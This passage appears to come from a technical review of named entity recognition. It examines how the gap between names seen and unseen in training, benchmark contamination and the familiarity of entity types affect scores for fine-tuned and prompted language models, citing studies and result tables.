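In one direct comparison, large language models have narrowed but not closed the gap between seen and unseen names. In *Padārtha*, the Sanskrit benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 86.3% of the names that occur in the labelled training data and 67.2% of those that do not, a gap of about 19 points, compared with about 50 to 60 points for smaller models fine-tuned on that data. "Unseen" is also less clear for large language models, because a name absent from the labelled training data may be common in their pretraining text.

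### Seen and unseen names in Sanskrit

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on the labelled verses and also trained a conditional random field as a baseline. They prompted three models without fine-tuning, giving each prompt five labelled examples similar to the test verse. A prompted model first marked the names and then assigned each one a type. The table shows recall in percent with five broad types, such as person and location.

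| Model | Method | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field | trained on labels | 71.9 | 8.8 | 63.1 |
| MuRIL (encoder) | fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 | 56.6 |
| ByT5-Sanskrit | fine-tuned | 81.9 | 22.4 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | prompted | 30.4 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | prompted | 59.3 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
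| Gemini 3 Flash | prompted | 86.3 | 67.2 | 19.1 |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 17.7 points on seen names but by only 0.7 points on unseen ones. Qwen's recall rose by 51.4 and 7.3 points, respectively. Both models thus learned much more about the names in the labelled verses than about how to find new ones. Fine-tuning also raised Gemma's precision from 48.0% to 78.7%.

When prompted, Qwen missed most names of both kinds, so its small gap between seen and unseen names is not evidence that it recognises unseen names well. Gemini was the only model that did well on both. With the benchmark's 18 detailed types, its recall was 76.4% on seen names and 55.6% on unseen ones, while the fine-tuned models found 14% to 21% of the unseen names.

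Gemini's precision was 66.3%, compared with about 79% for the fine-tuned models, so it found more names partly by marking more text. Its overall F1 was still the highest, at 71.1, compared with 63.8 for the best fine-tuned model.

Nobody fine-tuned Gemini on these labels, so fine-tuning can't explain its 19-point gap. The five examples in the prompt may have helped with seen names, if they included the same names with their labels. The unseen names are also probably harder in themselves. Because the researchers chose test verses with rare names, the unseen group is full of minor characters and places, while the epic's heroes are in the seen group. A model that knows the *Mahābhārata* from pretraining would know the heroes best. The researchers acknowledge that Gemini's pretraining data may have included the epic, since the text is public, although their system of types differs from existing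 annotations.

They also measured how much the name and the context each help predict the type. They trained one MuRIL classifier on names alone and another on contexts alone, then checked whether each input made the correct type more predictable than no input. On average, only the context did. This fits the low recall of the fine-tuned models, which had learned to depend on names, while half the names in the test are new. The name would probably be more informative in a benchmark with more repeated names.

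### Unlabelled names that a model already knows

A language model's pretraining data may include names that are missing from the labelled data. It may also include the benchmark itself, with its sentences and labels, because researchers publish such data on the web. This leakage can raise scores on both seen and unseen names, and outsiders can rarely check for it.

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) built the system in *GoLLIE* on Code-LLaMA, a language model trained on code. Code-LLaMA may have seen the benchmarks in training, because websites that host code also host benchmark files. The team couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data. They argue that their comparison with a baseline is still fair because both systems start from the same model. That seems reasonable for the difference between the two systems, but the scores could still be too high.

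Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models store names. Their experiment has three steps:

1. A model reads a CoNLL03 sentence, and the researchers copy its internal vector for the last piece of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower".
2. They feed this vector back into the same model without the sentence, together with a learned vector that acts as an instruction to write out the name.
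3. They count a success only if the model reproduces the whole name exactly.

The best models, which have up to seven billion parameters, reproduced as many as 65% of the names in the test set. One of them, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of random sequences of three word pieces. Whether a model reproduced a name depended mainly on how often the name occurs in the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, and less on how many word pieces the name contains.

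The 65% overstates how much the models had stored. About 13% of the names consist of a single piece, so the copied vector represents the whole name from the start. Phi-2 could recover 33% of the names from the last piece's input vector alone, before processing the sentence, compared with 64% from its middle layers. A model might also spell out a name correctly without being able to identify its type. But the effect of frequency suggests that the models had stored many of the names in CoNLL03, whether or not those names appear in the CoNLL03 training set.

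The same study provides evidence that models can handle names they have not stored. When Phi-2 was also given the sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names, against at most 19% of the random sequences. To copy a name from the sentence, Phi-2 had to identify where the name began, and it could apparently do this for rare names too. Morand and colleagues conclude that language models have specific mechanisms for handling names. However, the instruction was learned from CoNLL03 names, so the experiment does not show how well this ability transfers to other kinds of text.

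Finding the boundaries of possible names may be the easier part of NER for a language model. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) attached a classifier with fewer than 300,000 parameters to an early layer of a small LLaMA model. The classifier found 92.6% of the annotated names in 13 NER benchmarks it had not been trained on. Only 23.2% of the stretches of text it marked matched an annotation, but in samples from two of the benchmarks, GPT-4.1 mini accepted about 92% of the marked stretches as entities in a broad sense. The classifier does not assign types, and the results do not separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

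A model that knows an entity under one name may not recognise it under another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual questions and changed only the form of the name. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Models handled small changes in spelling well, but were less accurate with aliases and abbreviations. Accuracy was associated with both how often the particular form appeared and how often the entity appeared under all its names. The task was question answering, but the result suggests that counting one spelling in the pretraining text is a poor measure of how familiar an entity is to a model.

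### Tests of whether fine-tuned models memorise

High scores on standard benchmarks do not show that the gap has closed. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* fine-tuned eight open models, with three to nine billion parameters, on CoNLL03, OntoNotes, ACE2005 and GENIA, a biomedical corpus. The models copy out the sentence and insert labels around the names. With this format, LLaMA 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 93.85 on CoNLL03, slightly above the 93.64 of the best encoder-based system in the comparison. Encoder-based systems scored higher on OntoNotes (92.07 against 91.28) and GENIA (83.75 against 79.73).

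The study does not report separate scores for seen and unseen names, but a rough calculation shows that its overall CoNLL03 score is consistent with a gap of several points. About 52% of the test mentions exactly match mentions in the training data. If LLaMA scores 96 on these, as the older ELMo tagger did, it must average about 91.5 on the rest, compared with 87 for ELMo. If it scores 98 on the exact matches, its average on the rest falls to about 89.

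The researchers cite two experiments to support their claim that their models do not rely on memorised labels. They ran each experiment on CoNLL03 and on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version. Users have to rebuild CleanCoNLL with a script, so its finished form is unlikely to have leaked into pretraining data.

In one experiment, the researchers prompted the models with five examples and no fine-tuning. F1 was far lower than after fine-tuning, and they reason that models that had memorised the labels would have done well without it. But a model can have learned what a name refers to without having learned the annotation rules. For example, CoNLL03 labels "Permian" as miscellaneous in "Permian cash prices" because the word is used like an adjective. Even after fine-tuning, LLaMA labelled it a location, which breaks the rules but shows that the model had learned about the place. The study also lists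 a score of 90.91 for GPT-3 on CoNLL03 with prompting alone, so the smaller models' low scores may reflect their size.

In the other experiment, fine-tuning with arbitrary letters for the types, such as "C" for "LOC", changed average F1 by less than 0.2 points. The models therefore probably do not depend on the label words. But the names were still in the sentences, so a model that learned in pretraining that Milan is a city only had to learn in fine-tuning that cities get the letter C. It could then label Milan correctly without using the context.

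In one of the study's examples, "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", an encoder-based system missed the name and LLaMA found it. The researchers attribute the difference to LLaMA's extensive world knowledge and the encoder's limited exposure in pretraining. This is plausible, but the sentence also gives strong clues, since a national team recalls players. The example therefore doesn't establish whether LLaMA relied on prior knowledge or context.

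The two systems' errors differ in a way that resembles the Sanskrit results. Missed names made up 45.5% of the encoder's errors on CoNLL03 but only 13.7% of LLaMA's. Ordinary text or unannotated phrases marked as names made up 11.1% of the encoder's errors and 25.2% of LLaMA's. LLaMA's most common error, at 38.2%, was assigning the wrong type. Large language models thus seem less likely than encoders to overlook a name, but more likely to mark something the annotators left out.

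A stronger test would put names that appeared after a model's pretraining data ended in the same sentences as older names, as Hachmeier and Jäschke's benchmark of songs and artists does. Invented names would also rule out previous exposure, although they can resemble real ones. Gemini 3.0 scored high on the rare names that Pham and colleagues tested, which is encouraging for recent models. But those names are real, so some may have been in Gemini's pretraining data, and the test does not measure a gap between seen and unseen names.

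### Entity types that the training data lack

A similar problem affects tests of new entity types. In zero-shot NER, a model has to find names belonging to types for which it supposedly has no labelled examples, such as "programming language" or "musical instrument". This differs from finding unseen names, because both new and familiar types can include names the model has seen and names it hasn't.

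Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, made this possible with a small encoder by treating the type as part of the input. GLiNER reads the names of the desired types together with the sentence. It computes a vector q<sub>t</sub> for each type t and a vector S<sub>ij</sub> for each stretch of words from position i to position j, up to 12 words long. The score for a match is

φ(i, j, t) = σ(S<sub>ij</sub> · q<sub>t</sub>)

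where σ converts the product into a number between 0 and 1. Stretches that score above 0.5 are candidates, and GLiNER keeps the best ones that do not overlap. A user can therefore ask for a new type just by writing its name.

GLiNER's training data, PileNER, consist of about 45,000 passages in which ChatGPT labelled names with 13,000 types. The largest GLiNER, with 0.3 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 60.9 on seven benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with 47.5 for ChatGPT. But few of the types in these benchmarks were new to GLiNER. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) found in *FAMILIARITY* that PileNER and two similar datasets contain more than 80% of the types in the same seven benchmarks. They also found that models usually did better on these shared types than on the others. Among the shared types, each tenfold increase in training mentions was associated with a rise of four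 to eight points in F1.

Removing identical labels would not solve the problem, because "corporation" can stand in for "organisation". Golde and colleagues therefore measure how similar a test type is to the types in the training data. For a test type t, every training mention gets a similarity s between 0 and 1, which a separate language model computes from the names of the two types. The 1,000 highest similarities, in descending order, then enter a weighted average:

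Familiarity(t) = (Σ s<sub>k</sub> / k) / (Σ 1 / k), summed over k = 1, …, 1,000

The weight 1/k gives the closest matches the most influence. In an invented example, the test type is "person", and the training data contain 100 mentions of type "human" with a similarity of 0.8 and 900 of type "location" with a similarity of 0.3. A plain average would be 0.35, but Familiarity is about 0.65 because the 100 "human" mentions carry almost 70% of the weight. The score for a whole test is the average over its types.

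Golde and colleagues trained GLiNER on five datasets that programs or language models had labelled, and tested it on the seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Familiarity | Zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| PileNER | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 |

High familiarity goes with high F1, but these datasets also differ in the quality and density of their labels. A fairer comparison uses a single dataset and varies only which entity types are kept. When Golde and colleagues kept the NuNER types most similar to the test types, F1 was 42.5 to 45.8, depending on how they selected the types. When they kept the least similar types, F1 was 23.7 to 28.0. For PileNER, the difference between the most and least similar types was 12.5 to 13.7 points.

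Familiarity does not predict every result. One PileNER subset with a familiarity of 0.389 led to a higher F1 than another with 0.551. Across individual types, the correlation between familiarity and F1 was only 0.30 to 0.52. The measure also ignores what a model learned in pretraining, as Golde and colleagues point out, so a type can have low familiarity even if the pretraining data covered it extensively.

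In *SLIMER-IT*, Zamai, Rigutini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several systems on Italian news with only three entity types (person, organisation and location). They then tested the systems on eleven new types, including animals, diseases and food. GNER, which is based on an eight-billion-parameter language model, scored 90.3 on the original types in news, 82.5 to 88.9 on the same types in fiction and political speeches, and 1.2 on the new types. GLiNER scored below 1 on the new types, so its ability to handle new types depends on training with a wide variety of them.

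SLIMER-IT, which uses the same language model as GNER, scored 54.7 on the new types. Each of its prompts covers one type and includes a definition and annotation advice. Without the definition and advice it scored 30.9, so they account for a little under half of its lead over GNER. On the three original types, it scored slightly lower than GNER. For most of these systems, changing the domain lowered scores much less than changing the types.

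GoLLIE also relies on written definitions. Sainz and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12 datasets, mostly news and biomedical text, with each type's guidelines in the prompt. During training, they sometimes replaced type names with placeholders so that the model could not rely on the names. The guidelines raised average F1 on new datasets from 42.3 to 55.3. For the type "trailer" (a film preview), F1 rose from 0 to 76.4.

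They report seen and unseen types separately. Their averages appear below, together with the gap after leaving out one dataset, the names in WikiEvents.

| Model | Seen types | Unseen types | Gap | Gap without WikiEvents names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without guidelines, 7B | 41.2 | 31.6 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| GoLLIE 7B | 54.6 | 47.5 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| GoLLIE 13B | 54.2 | 48.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| GoLLIE 34B | 54.7 | 51.4 | 3.3 | −3.0 |

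Sainz and colleagues note that the gap shrinks with guidelines and with model size. But most of GoLLIE's remaining gap comes from WikiEvents, where the smallest version scores 81.5 on seen types and zero on four unseen ones, such as "abstract" and "side of conflict". This version scores higher on unseen types in eight of the eleven datasets that contain both kinds.

This does not mean that new types are easier, because some of the "seen" types share only a label with the training data. In the literature dataset, for instance, "person" means a person who is not a writer, which contradicts what GoLLIE learned from news. GoLLIE also tended to label political parties as organisations, because its training datasets do so. A familiar type can therefore mislead a model, much as a familiar name can when it has a different type in the test data.

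GoLLIE's prompts also include a few example names for each type, such as "Java" and "Python" for programming languages. Removing these examples lowered its average F1 from 55.3 to 49.9. The examples help explain the type, but they also show the model some names with their correct labels. Where the guidelines had no examples, the team took them from the dataset's training data or chose them by hand, so some names in a "zero-shot" test may not be entirely unseen either.
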